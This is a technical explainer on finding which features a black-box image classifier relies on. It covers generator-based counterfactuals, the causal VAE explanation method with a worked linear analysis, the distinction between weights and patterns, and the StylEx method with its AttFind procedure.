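# Recovering which input features a black-box predictor relies on, using generative models

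## What it means for a predictor to use a feature

In machine learning, a predictor is a fixed function that maps an input to an output, such as a chest X-ray to a probability of pneumonia, a loan application to a risk of default, or a photograph to an animal's name. A predictor that outputs a class is called a classifier. High accuracy does not show which properties of the input the output depends on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital. Testing often misses such failures because the test images contain the same tags and markers as the training images.

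One way to find such dependencies is to use a generator, a second model that produces inputs such as images from a short list of numbers. An investigator searches for changes to those numbers that alter the predictor's output, then looks at what changed in the image. The last step is the weak point, because properties in real data are correlated. For example, a broad smile usually comes with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. If all of these change at once and the label changes too, the investigator can't tell which of them mattered.

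### Predictors, generators and counterfactuals

Black-box access means that the investigator sees neither the predictor's weights (the numbers that training fitted) nor its activations (the intermediate values on the way to an output). Some predictors return only a label. Others return a score for each class, either a probability or a logit, the log-odds that a sigmoid function converts into a probability. Some also provide the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which is how fast the score would rise or fall as each pixel changes. The method in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) requires both class probabilities and gradients, so the term "black box" alone doesn't specify what access a method needs. If an edit lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.95 to 0.55, the label doesn't change, so an investigator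 who sees only labels would miss the effect. A score would show the drop, and a gradient would have indicated beforehand which pixel changes would cause it.

A generator g takes a latent code z, often a few hundred numbers, and returns an input g(z) made up of far more numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. A latent direction w is a direction in the space of codes along which the generated inputs change consistently. For example, as the step size s grows, g(z + s·w) might show the same face with a widening smile. Feeding these images to the predictor f gives f(g(z + s·w)), the output as a function of the step size.

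A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the objective, which rewards the decoder for assigning the original image a high probability and subtracts a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. It makes the codes of real images fill roughly the region that the prior covers, so a random draw from the prior decodes into a plausible new image.

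A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator g turns random codes into images, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to increase the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(g(z))) over real images x and random codes z, and adjusts g to decrease it. GANs such as StyleGAN2 produce sharp faces, but editing a particular photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this inversion step is imperfect and can shift facial details.

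A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the Gaussian noise mixed into an image at varying strengths. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. In a standard diffusion model, the starting noise is as large as the image and has no convenient directions for editing, so Kirchner and colleagues use a diffusion autoencoder. It has a compact semantic code z for properties such as expression and age, and a stochastic code for details such as hair pattern and skin texture. They edit a face by replacing z with z + s·w, keeping the stochastic code, and decoding.

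A counterfactual is an altered version of an input, made to change the predictor's output. The usual method looks for an x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) + λ·ℓ(f(x′), y′), where d measures the distance from the original x, ℓ penalizes outputs other than the desired y′, and λ sets the balance between the two. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), a bank's system rejects a loan applicant but would have accepted her if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. For images, the search can use a generator. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the generic procedure, which needs gradients. It encodes the image, moves the code in small steps that raise the predictor's score until the score reaches the target, and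 decodes the result. A method's flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes after the edit.

Heatmaps, the more traditional way to explain image predictions, give every pixel a number for its contribution to the output. They work well when a feature can be identified by its location, as with the copyright tag, but are much less useful when several properties share the same pixels. Delzer and Bender mention networks that "detected" cancer from staining patterns peculiar to a scanner or laboratory. Stain and tissue occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the malignant cells is equally consistent with a sound classifier and one that relies on the stain. A counterfactual that recolors the tissue without changing its structure could distinguish the two, if the generator can make that edit.

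### Used and correlated features

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues define an aspect of the data as helping to explain a classifier if intervening to change that aspect, with the others held fixed, changes the output. A predictor uses a feature in the same sense. A correlated feature varies with a used feature in the data, but changing it alone does not change the output.

A predictor's output can be strongly correlated with a feature the predictor does not use. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, that each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9, and the predictor's logit is 3x₁. The logit then also has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, and it averages 2.7 among inputs with x₂ = 1 and −2.7 among inputs with x₂ = −1. This happens only because x₂ is correlated with x₁, which the predictor does use. If x₁ is held at 1, the logit stays at 3, a probability of about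 0.95, whatever value x₂ takes.

The averages describe what happens when one observes x₂, and the constant 3 describes what happens when one sets it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) traces a confusion in the explanation literature to this difference. The paper examines the Shapley value, a score from game theory that credits a feature with the average change in expected output when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. In its smallest example, two binary features always agree and the predictor returns the first. If "known" means observed, the second feature gets a credit of plus or minus a quarter. If it means set, the credit is zero, which is correct because the output does not depend on that feature. For the input above, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, the same calculation splits the logit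 of 3 into 1.785 for x₁ and 1.215 for x₂ under observation, and into 3 and 0 under setting.

Whether the first split is an error depends on what one wants to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Observational Shapley values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model had never received as an input. This is false as an account of the model, but it might still be informative about the world. When the researchers simulated drug responses that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Interventional values did better for loan applicants, where changing the features they ranked highest cut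 the predicted risk of default far more than changing the features that observational values ranked highest.

Explaining a predictor is therefore a different task from explaining the true label. A predictor may output "pneumonia" because of a hospital's marker, even though whether the patient has pneumonia depends on the lungs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make it a principle to derive explanations from the classifier's output, never from the true classes. Faithfulness is the agreement between the features an explanation shows and the features the predictor uses, whether or not those features make medical sense. If a predictor relies only on the marker, a picture in which only the marker changes is a faithful explanation, and a picture of spreading lung disease is not.

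### Realistic edits and isolating edits

The problem with the definition is that it requires edits that produce inputs rarely found in the data. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.436. One could show that x₂ has no effect by setting it to −1 and observing that the logit stays at 3. But that value is 4.36 standard deviations below the mean, and only about one in 150,000 inputs with x₁ = 1 has an x₂ that low.

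This is harmless for the formula 3x₁, which is the same everywhere, but a trained predictor may not behave the same way on all inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) generated a response from x₁ plus a little noise, added an irrelevant feature x₂ correlated with x₁ (correlation parameter 0.9), and trained random forests on samples of 200 points. The forests' predictions followed x₁ near the data but varied with both features away from it, so shuffling the values of x₂ between rows changed the predictions and made x₂ look important. Under the definition, these forests do use x₂, but mostly on inputs that would almost never occur. With real variables, such combinations can be absurd. Hooker and Mentch mention pregnant men, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds retired children. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore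 require that the altered combination occur naturally in the data.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns of a drawback to that requirement: shuffling a feature only among rows where the others are similar can substantially underestimate its importance when the features are highly correlated. In the two-feature example, only 19 percent of the variance of x₁ remains once x₂ is known. By the formula that Hooker and Mentch derive for linear models, the measured importance of x₁ would fall to 19 percent of its unrestricted value, even though the predictor uses only x₁. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still records a disagreement between researchers who would set features for almost every purpose and those who object that doing so tests the model where there are no data.

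Generators lean heavily towards realism because they learn by imitating the data. Suppose two properties are correlated in the training images, but the coordinates of the code are independent. If each coordinate controlled only one property, random codes would produce every combination, including ones missing from the data, and the model would fit the data worse. Träuble and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a model that matches the data distribution exactly must mix the two properties in its coordinates. Their experiments, part of a study of 4,260 models, support this result. In images of simple three-dimensional scenes where object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, a score for how hard the two are to separate averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair.

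The isolating edit is still possible. A linear generator that reproduced the two-feature data could produce x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, but only by moving the code 4.36 standard deviations from its position at x₂ = 0.9, into a region that training almost never visited. When the generator is trained to influence the logit, the direction it recovers moves both features together. Träuble and colleagues found that their decoders could render combinations of size and angle absent from training, and that as few as 100 labeled examples substantially improved the separation of the two. Kirchner and colleagues used labels for individual facial movements to correct their edit directions, which reduced the average correlation between movements from 0.16 in real images to 0.09 in generated ones. However, *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full supervision,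 correlated factors cannot go into statistically independent parts of a code, and proposes independence conditional on the correlated attributes instead. Recent image models also have trouble separating correlated properties. When *Omni-Attribute* (2025) transferred Vincent van Gogh's identity to new scenes, his hairstyle mostly transferred too. The paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of identity, and for some pairs of properties, changing one alone may have no definite meaning.

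### Adversarial examples

Dropping the demand for realism creates the opposite danger, that the altered input will be an adversarial example, which is an input changed so slightly that a person hardly notices but a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such changes to images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that gets a wrong label though it looks unchanged to a person. Such an input is worthless as an explanation because comparing it with the original shows no meaningful feature.

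The method given earlier for generating counterfactuals also generates adversarial examples. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the change means anything to a person. Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. On this view, a perfect digit classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples. The argument is sound as a matter of definition, but it relies on the true label, which is the wrong criterion for finding the features a classifier uses. If adding a small copyright tag makes a classifier label a photograph of a car "horse", the result is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but an auditor needs to see it because it shows that the classifier uses the tag.

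A change that people cannot see may still alter a feature the predictor uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well in real data but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans. A predictor that relies on these patterns fully meets the definition of using them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts this explanation for some adversarial examples but argues that others, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots of one set of weights and do not correspond to any feature of the data.

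Making the edit through a generator reduces the risk of adversarial changes but doesn't remove it. In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues report that when they penalized the distance between the original and the counterfactual, their generator began to add imperceptible noise that changed the predicted class. Diffusion models can make an edit more realistic, but *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that gradients taken at their noisy intermediate steps may also produce adversarial changes.

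Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measured the effect on animal faces with a StyleGAN2 generator. Four earlier gradient-based methods flipped between 92 and 98 percent of predictions. The researchers also computed a semantic margin, which is positive when the edited image falls among real examples of the target class in the feature space of a network trained to withstand adversarial changes. The four methods' average margins ranged from −0.48 to 0.05. The researchers' own method, which penalizes abrupt changes in such a feature space, flipped 95 percent of predictions with a margin of 0.74, so flip rates alone would not have distinguished it from the others. A high margin is evidence that an edited cat really looks more like a dog, but its ears, muzzle and fur may all have changed. Testing whether the explanation identified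 the right feature requires a classifier whose used feature is known in advance, such as one with a shortcut planted in its training data.

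## A variational autoencoder that splits latent factors by their effect on the classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explain a fixed classifier by training a VAE whose latent code has two groups of factors. Changing the K factors called α should change the classifier's output. The L factors called β should account for the remaining variety in the images without affecting the output. On handwritten digits, for instance, changing α might close the loops that turn a 3 into an 8, while changing β thickens or slants the strokes. An investigator can then vary one factor at a time and see how the images change, without having to label attributes such as slant in advance.

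### Information flow

The method is based on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run from the latent factors α and β to the input X, and from X to the classifier's output Y. The factors are independent of one another and have no causes in the graph. Because α and β have identical positions in the graph, only training distinguishes them. It adjusts the generator until whatever the classifier responds to varies with α.

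To measure how strongly α affects Y, the paper uses information flow, a quantity that Ay and Polani introduced in 2008. Suppose one sets α to some value, draws β at random many times, generates the images, and averages the classifier's probabilities for each class. Write p(y | do(α)) for this average, where "do" marks a value that someone sets, and p̄(y) for its average over all values of α. The information flow is

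I(α → Y) = E_α [ Σ_y p(y | do(α)) · log( p(y | do(α)) / p̄(y) ) ].

The information flow is zero if setting α makes no difference to the class probabilities. For example, suppose α takes two values equally often, and the average probability of "8" is 0.9 at one value and 0.1 at the other. If α is unknown, the two classes are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Knowing α reduces the uncertainty to 0.33 nats, so the information flow is about 0.37 nats.

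Mutual information has the same formula except that α is observed instead of set. The two quantities can differ greatly for correlated features, but they are equal for α because the code's coordinates are independent. Observing α = 1 reveals nothing about β, so the images observed with α = 1 are the same mixture as those produced by setting α to 1. The influence of α is therefore I(α; Y), the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing α, which can be estimated from samples. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that this causal reading depends on their modeling choices, since mutual information in general measures only correlation.

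Averaging over β can hide an effect of α. If α raised the probability of "8" for thick strokes and lowered it equally for thin ones, the changes would cancel and I(α; Y) would be zero. The paper also analyzes a variant, I(α; Y | β), which holds β fixed and would detect this effect. The experiments use the simpler I(α; Y).

### Training and the choice of K, L and λ

Training looks for the generator that maximizes

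I(α; Y) + λ · D,

where D measures how closely the generated inputs match the data. For images, D is the usual VAE objective. Without it, the generator could increase the influence of α by producing images unlike any in the data. A very large λ has the opposite effect, because the influence term then hardly matters.

At each training step on the digits 3 and 8, the procedure draws 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each α, decodes the resulting 2,500 codes, and passes the images to the classifier. It then uses the classifier's input gradients to adjust the generator. The classifier's probabilities alone would be enough to measure the information flow of a finished generator, but not to train one this way.

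A search sets K, L and λ. It starts with no α factors and adds β factors until the fit to the data stops improving, which fixes the total number of factors. It then converts β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until the fit recovers to roughly its earlier level. The search stops when another α factor no longer adds influence, and keeps the settings from before that last conversion.

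Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this description too vague to implement without further assumptions, for example about when a quantity has stopped improving. For the 3/8 classifier, their search selected one α factor, nine β factors and λ = 0.001, while the original selected one α factor, seven β factors and λ = 0.05. They report that the explanations did not differ significantly. Training took roughly five to six times as long as training an ordinary VAE of the same design. They also tried to extend the method to a movie-review classifier, but could not get it to work. The text VAE worked on its own, but adding the influence term did not successfully separate α from β.

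### Two classifiers with known answers

For very simple classifiers one can work out what the method should find. Suppose the data are isotropic, meaning that the N features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The classifier is linear, with p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(aᵀx), where a is the vector of weights and σ is an S-shaped function. The generator is also linear:

x = w_α α + W_β β + noise.

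Here w_α is the direction in which the input moves as α increases, and the columns of W_β are the directions for the N − 1 factors in β. The paper proves in Proposition 3 that, for any λ above zero, the objective is highest when w_α is parallel to a and the β directions are perpendicular to a and to one another. The result assumes that every direction has length √(1 − γ), where γ is the noise variance, and that σ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

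This is because the output depends on the input only through the score aᵀx. Any β direction not perpendicular to a would add random variation to the score at each value of α, so α would carry less information about the output. Reproducing isotropic data also requires perpendicular directions of equal length, so the two terms of the objective do not conflict. If the classifier uses only x₁, then α changes only x₁, which is the correct explanation.

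The terms conflict for an "and" classifier, which outputs a high probability only when x₁ and x₂ are both positive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explained this classifier using two α factors and no β factors. The influence term aligns both factors with the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ rise together, because the class probability varies most in that direction. With a small λ, the two sweeps therefore look alike, and neither shows that the classifier applies two separate conditions. A larger λ separates the directions, because two parallel directions cannot reproduce isotropic data. The explanation therefore depends on the user's choice of λ as well as on the classifier.

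### Digits and clothing

The first image classifier distinguished 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 99.6 percent accuracy. Varying the single α factor opened and closed the loops and changed the predicted class, while varying the seven β factors changed properties such as thickness and slant without changing the class. For a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s, increasing one α factor extended the left branch of a 4 until it closed into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed fixed.

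The second test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and a classifier that distinguished T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 percent accuracy. The explanation had two α factors, which had a large information flow to the output, and four β factors, which had a small one. To randomize one factor at a time, the researchers encoded each validation image, replaced one coordinate of its code with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result, and recorded the classifier's accuracy. They also measured accuracy on images encoded and decoded without replacement, to separate the effect of each factor from reconstruction error. Randomizing an α factor reduced accuracy substantially, while randomizing a β factor hardly affected it. Verhoeven and colleagues obtained the same pattern and extended the test to both digit classifiers.

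In the clothing experiment, the information flow from α reached about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of log 3 (about 1.10). The paper's bound implies that someone who knew only α could guess the classifier's output with an error below 5 percent. The paper treats this as a certificate that the generator is powerful enough.

These results show that α controls the output and β does not. They are weaker evidence about which features the classifier uses, because changing α may change several of them at once. The loops of an 8 also distinguish the true classes, so a generator trained on the true labels would probably have produced similar sweeps. Nobody knew independently which features the convolutional network relied on, so the images could not be checked against a known answer.

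### Correlated data

Proposition 3 assumes isotropic data, but real features are correlated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not solve the correlated case. For a linear generator, however, the derivation takes only a few lines. Let the data be normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and let the generator x = w_α α + W_β β have no noise, as many factors as there are features, and a perfect fit to the data. A perfect fit means that

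w_α w_αᵀ + W_β W_βᵀ = S.

Since α affects the output only through the score aᵀx, it cannot carry more information about the output than the score does. It carries that much only if α alone determines the score, which requires W_βᵀa = 0. Multiplying the equation by a then removes the second term and leaves

w_α (w_αᵀa) = S a.

The expression in brackets is a single number, so w_α is proportional to S a. For isotropic data, S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so w_α is parallel to a, as in Proposition 3.

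For the predictor with logit 3x₁ and the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the α direction is (1, 0.9) and the β direction is (0, 0.436). Each unit increase in α raises x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 0.9, although the predictor does not use x₂. Varying β changes only x₂ and leaves the output unchanged.

The entries of S a are the covariances of the features with the score. A sweep of α therefore shows the average input at each value of the score, which one could find by observing the data and the predictor's outputs, without a generator. The causal claim about α is still true, because setting α does change the output, but it doesn't carry over to each feature that α changes. The test that randomizes one factor at a time would not reveal this problem, because randomizing α would reduce agreement with the predictor's original labels to chance and randomizing β would change no labels, which is the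 best possible result on that test.

A smaller λ does not help in this setting either, if the lengths of the directions are free. The generator can then make the score vary more than it does in the data, which increases the influence of α. This worsens the fit least when the distribution of inputs at each score stays as it is in the data. The steps along α become longer, but their direction remains S a.

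Now compare a second predictor, which gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight.

| | Weights a | α direction | β direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ only | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (0, 0.436) |
| Uses x₁ and x₂ equally | (1, 1) | (0.975, 0.975) | (0.224, −0.224) |
| Angle between the two predictors | 45° | 3° | 45° |

The weight vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the α directions differ by only 3 degrees, too little to notice in a row of images. Any method that shows the covariance of features with the output has this problem, because the two predictors' logits have a correlation of 0.975 on the data. The β directions are 45 degrees apart, like the weight vectors. Each predictor's β directions must be perpendicular to its weight vector a, whatever S is, so in this linear setting the full set of β directions determines the weights up to a constant factor.

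The factors that have no effect therefore provide the evidence about what a predictor does not use, but they can also change features that it does use. The second predictor uses both features, but its β factor raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and the output stays constant. So a feature must change alone in a β sweep for the sweep to show that it is unused. Subtracting the β movement from the α movement can also isolate one feature's effect. For the first predictor, increasing α by 1 while decreasing β by 2.06 raises x₁ by 1 and keeps x₂ fixed, and the logit still rises by 3.

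None of this is exact for image generators and neural networks, because the directions curve and a factor's effect can vary from image to image. But the training objective still pushes α to move correlated features together.

### Weights and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a linear model's weights, which they call filters, from its activation patterns. The weights combine measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, to recover a signal, and the pattern shows how strongly that signal appears in each channel. They prove that, for a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the data covariance times the weights, which is the same expression as the α direction. The weights and pattern have the same direction for every such model only if the channels are uncorrelated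 and have equal variance.

They recommend patterns for interpretation because they want to learn about the brain. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located, but a classifier can give a large weight to a channel that contains no signal from it. In their simplest example, channel x₁ records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel x₂ records only the heartbeat. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

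The same pattern is misleading for someone auditing the classifier. Changing x₂ with x₁ fixed changes the output, so by the definition of use the classifier relies on both channels. An α sweep would hide the reliance on x₂ because it would move only x₁. The β factor, here the heartbeat, raises both channels together without affecting the output, whereas the output of a classifier that used only x₁ would change. So an α sweep can show a feature that the predictor ignores and omit one that it uses, and in both cases the β sweep provides the information needed to correct the error.

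*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the term suppressors for variables like x₂, which are not associated with the target themselves but help a model remove irrelevant variation from other variables. Its example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age. In photographs, lighting and weather could be suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calculates that the pattern gives a suppressor no importance, while shuffling the feature's values gives it some. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats importance assigned to a suppressor as a false positive. That makes sense for learning about the disease, but a score of zero would mislead a hospital that wants to know whether its model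 uses age.

The two kinds of picture can differ greatly for brain scans. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) presents a linear model that predicts age and supplies both a generative map, which shows the effect of age on the image, and a map of weights. The generative maps showed familiar signs of aging, such as a thinner cortex and larger ventricles, and stayed consistent as the training set grew. The weight maps varied with the size of the training set and did not match the known biology, partly because the weights also include corrections for overall brightness and scanner artifacts. The paper favors the generative maps for human readers because they are easier to understand, but they do not show the brightness corrections, and a change in brightness could alter the prediction.

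### What the data leave undetermined

The β directions are useful evidence only if training finds them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone cannot identify the separate factors behind them. Any code with independent coordinates can be rewritten in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, while the generated data keep exactly the same distribution. With normally distributed codes, a rotation is enough. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings such as the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without labels they found no reliable way to pick out the models that had separated the factors well.

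The classifier's output supplies some of the missing information. In the linear case with one α factor, it fixes the α direction up to its sign and the set of directions the β factors can jointly produce. It does not fix the individual β factors, since rotating them among themselves changes neither the influence of α nor the fit. Suppose the predictor that uses only x₁ also ignores a third input, x₃, which is independent of the others. One β factor might move x₂ and another x₃, or both might move x₂ and x₃ in different proportions. The output stays constant either way, so the evidence is equally good, but with dozens of factors the mixed version would be much harder to read. The same ambiguity arises with several α factors. Additional data can help, such as pairs of images that share most of their factors. Träuble and colleagues report that training on such pairs can separate even correlated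 factors.

The recognizable β factors on the digits, such as thickness and slant, must therefore come partly from a preference built into the VAE. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this preference to a computational shortcut in which the encoder usually treats its uncertainty about each coordinate as independent of the others. This shortcut breaks the symmetry under rotation and pushes the generator's directions to be perpendicular to one another, like those of principal component analysis (PCA), which are ordered by how much the data vary along them. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) concludes that a linear VAE with this kind of encoder has a unique best decoder, apart from the order and signs of its factors.

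That preference can conflict with the explanation. In the two-feature data, the PCA directions are the diagonal along which x₁ and x₂ rise together (variance 1.9) and the diagonal along which one rises as the other falls (variance 0.1). Scaled to fit the data, they are exactly the α and β directions of the predictor that weights both features equally. If the VAE's preference outweighed the influence term, the predictor that uses only x₁ would get these directions too, and an investigator who overlooked the remaining effect of β would conclude that it uses both features. Randomizing β would flip about 10 percent of the predicted labels, compared with 48 percent for α. A β factor should therefore have almost no effect in absolute terms, not just much less effect than α.

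Noise in the decoder can remove the evidence that distinguishes the two predictors. In the best linear VAE, the length of each direction is the square root of the difference between its variance in the data and the noise variance. As the noise variance approaches 0.1, the direction in which x₁ and x₂ move apart shrinks to zero. The generator can still produce plausible inputs, but it can no longer change x₂ without changing x₁, so sweeps of its one remaining factor would look the same for both predictors.

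## StylEx: a GAN trained with the classifier it explains

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested their VAE on small grayscale pictures, and its α factors tend to change correlated features together. StylEx, a method from Google, works on photographs and uses a type of generator that already has thousands of fairly specific controls. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (*Explaining in Style*, 2021) train such a generator under the guidance of a fixed classifier, then change the generator's controls one at a time and keep those that change the classifier's output most. Given a photograph of a cat, StylEx produces edited copies, perhaps one with folded ears and one with an open mouth, each with its new probability of "dog".

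### StyleSpace

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which first uses a small network to turn a random code z into a second code w of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator computes its own style parameters from w, as weighted sums plus constants. The layers then build the image out of feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values. Each style parameter controls how strongly one of these maps varies. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call the space of all the style parameters StyleSpace. For images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, StyleSpace has 9,088 coordinates, of which 3,040 affect only color.

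Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labeled them with classifiers for attributes such as gray hair and lipstick, and measured how close each coordinate came to capturing at most one attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, z scored 0.31, w scored 0.54 and StyleSpace scored 0.75. Changing one coordinate of w affects style parameters throughout the generator, whereas changing one StyleSpace coordinate directly affects only one feature map.

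The coordinates do not separate every attribute. For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 generated faces that clearly had the attribute, ranked the coordinates by how far and how consistently their values departed from the average, and inspected the top 30. They found at least one coordinate that controlled the attribute on its own for 16 attributes, including gray hair, but none for the other ten, which included youth and high cheekbones. An age classifier can still be explained without a single control for youth, because the explanation should list components of youth, such as hair color. But if a classifier relied on cheekbones, no coordinate would show them changing alone.

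StyleSpace has an advantage over a code with independent coordinates, which Träuble and colleagues proved must mix correlated properties if it matches the data exactly. The 9,088 style parameters all come from the same 512 numbers, so their values can be correlated and the proof doesn't apply. For example, one coordinate could control the width of a smile and another the narrowing of the eyes. The two values would rise together in typical faces, but an investigator could still change one without changing the other. A trained generator could have such coordinates, but it isn't guaranteed to.

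### Training with the classifier

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns from images alone, so its coordinates may not capture what a particular classifier responds to. StylEx includes the classifier in training, which requires access to its class probabilities and input gradients. At each step, an encoder E turns a real image x into a code, and the classifier C scores the same image. The generator G computes its style parameters from the code and the score, then produces a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).

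The encoder lets StylEx explain a particular photograph instead of a randomly generated one. The generator also receives the classifier's output. Each style parameter is a weighted sum of the generator's inputs, so it can depend directly on that output. Lang and colleagues argue that StyleSpace therefore contains more attributes that affect the classifier's decision.

Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

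L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The adversarial loss, L_adv, is high when the discriminator recognizes the generated images as fake. The regularizer L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the code to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss has three parts:

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁.

The first part adds up the pixel differences. LPIPS compares the two images in the feature space of a pretrained network to approximate how similar they look to a person. The last part encodes the reconstruction and compares its code with the original image's.

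The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction and for the original:

L_cls = Σ_y C_y(x′) · log( C_y(x′) / C_y(x) ).

A classifier for diabetic macular edema (DME), a swelling of the central retina, might give a scan a 0.95 probability of DME. If the reconstruction omits a few small deposits, the pixel loss hardly changes because the deposits cover so little of the image. But if the omission lowers the probability to 0.05, L_cls is about 2.65, compared with zero for a reconstruction that keeps the original score. The generator therefore has to learn to draw the deposits, or something that has the same effect on the classifier. L_cls also helps later, because the effect of an edit is easier to measure when reconstruction alone does not shift the score.

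### AttFind

After training, the AttFind procedure searches StyleSpace for the coordinates that matter to the classifier, using the classifier's scores but not its gradients. To explain the class "dog", it takes a set of images that the classifier does not label "dog". For each image, it moves each coordinate in turn by a fixed amount, up and then down, generates the edited image, and records the change in the dog logit. It averages these changes over the images and selects the coordinate and direction with the highest average. It then removes the images whose logit rose by more than a threshold t, treating them as explained, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no images remain or when it has found a preset number of coordinates.

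The table below gives invented values for the change in the dog logit for three coordinates and four cats. Each coordinate moves in the direction that raises the logit, and t is 1.

| Coordinate | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average, all four | Average, cats 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears fold | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Muzzle lengthens | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
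| Mouth opens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

AttFind first selects the ears, whose average effect is 1.5, and removes cats 1 and 2. The mouth has the highest average for the remaining two cats, so AttFind selects it next, removes both cats and stops. It never selects the muzzle, although the muzzle's average effect across all four cats is larger than the mouth's. Removing cats after each selection keeps the list short and varied, but the classifier may still use features that are missing from the list.

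AttFind can also miss a feature when moving its coordinate in either direction raises the target logit on average, because the procedure then sets the coordinate's effect to zero. Suppose a plant classifier treats unusually dark and unusually pale leaves as sick. Making a healthy leaf of normal color either darker or paler would raise the "sick" logit, so AttFind would ignore leaf color when explaining that class.

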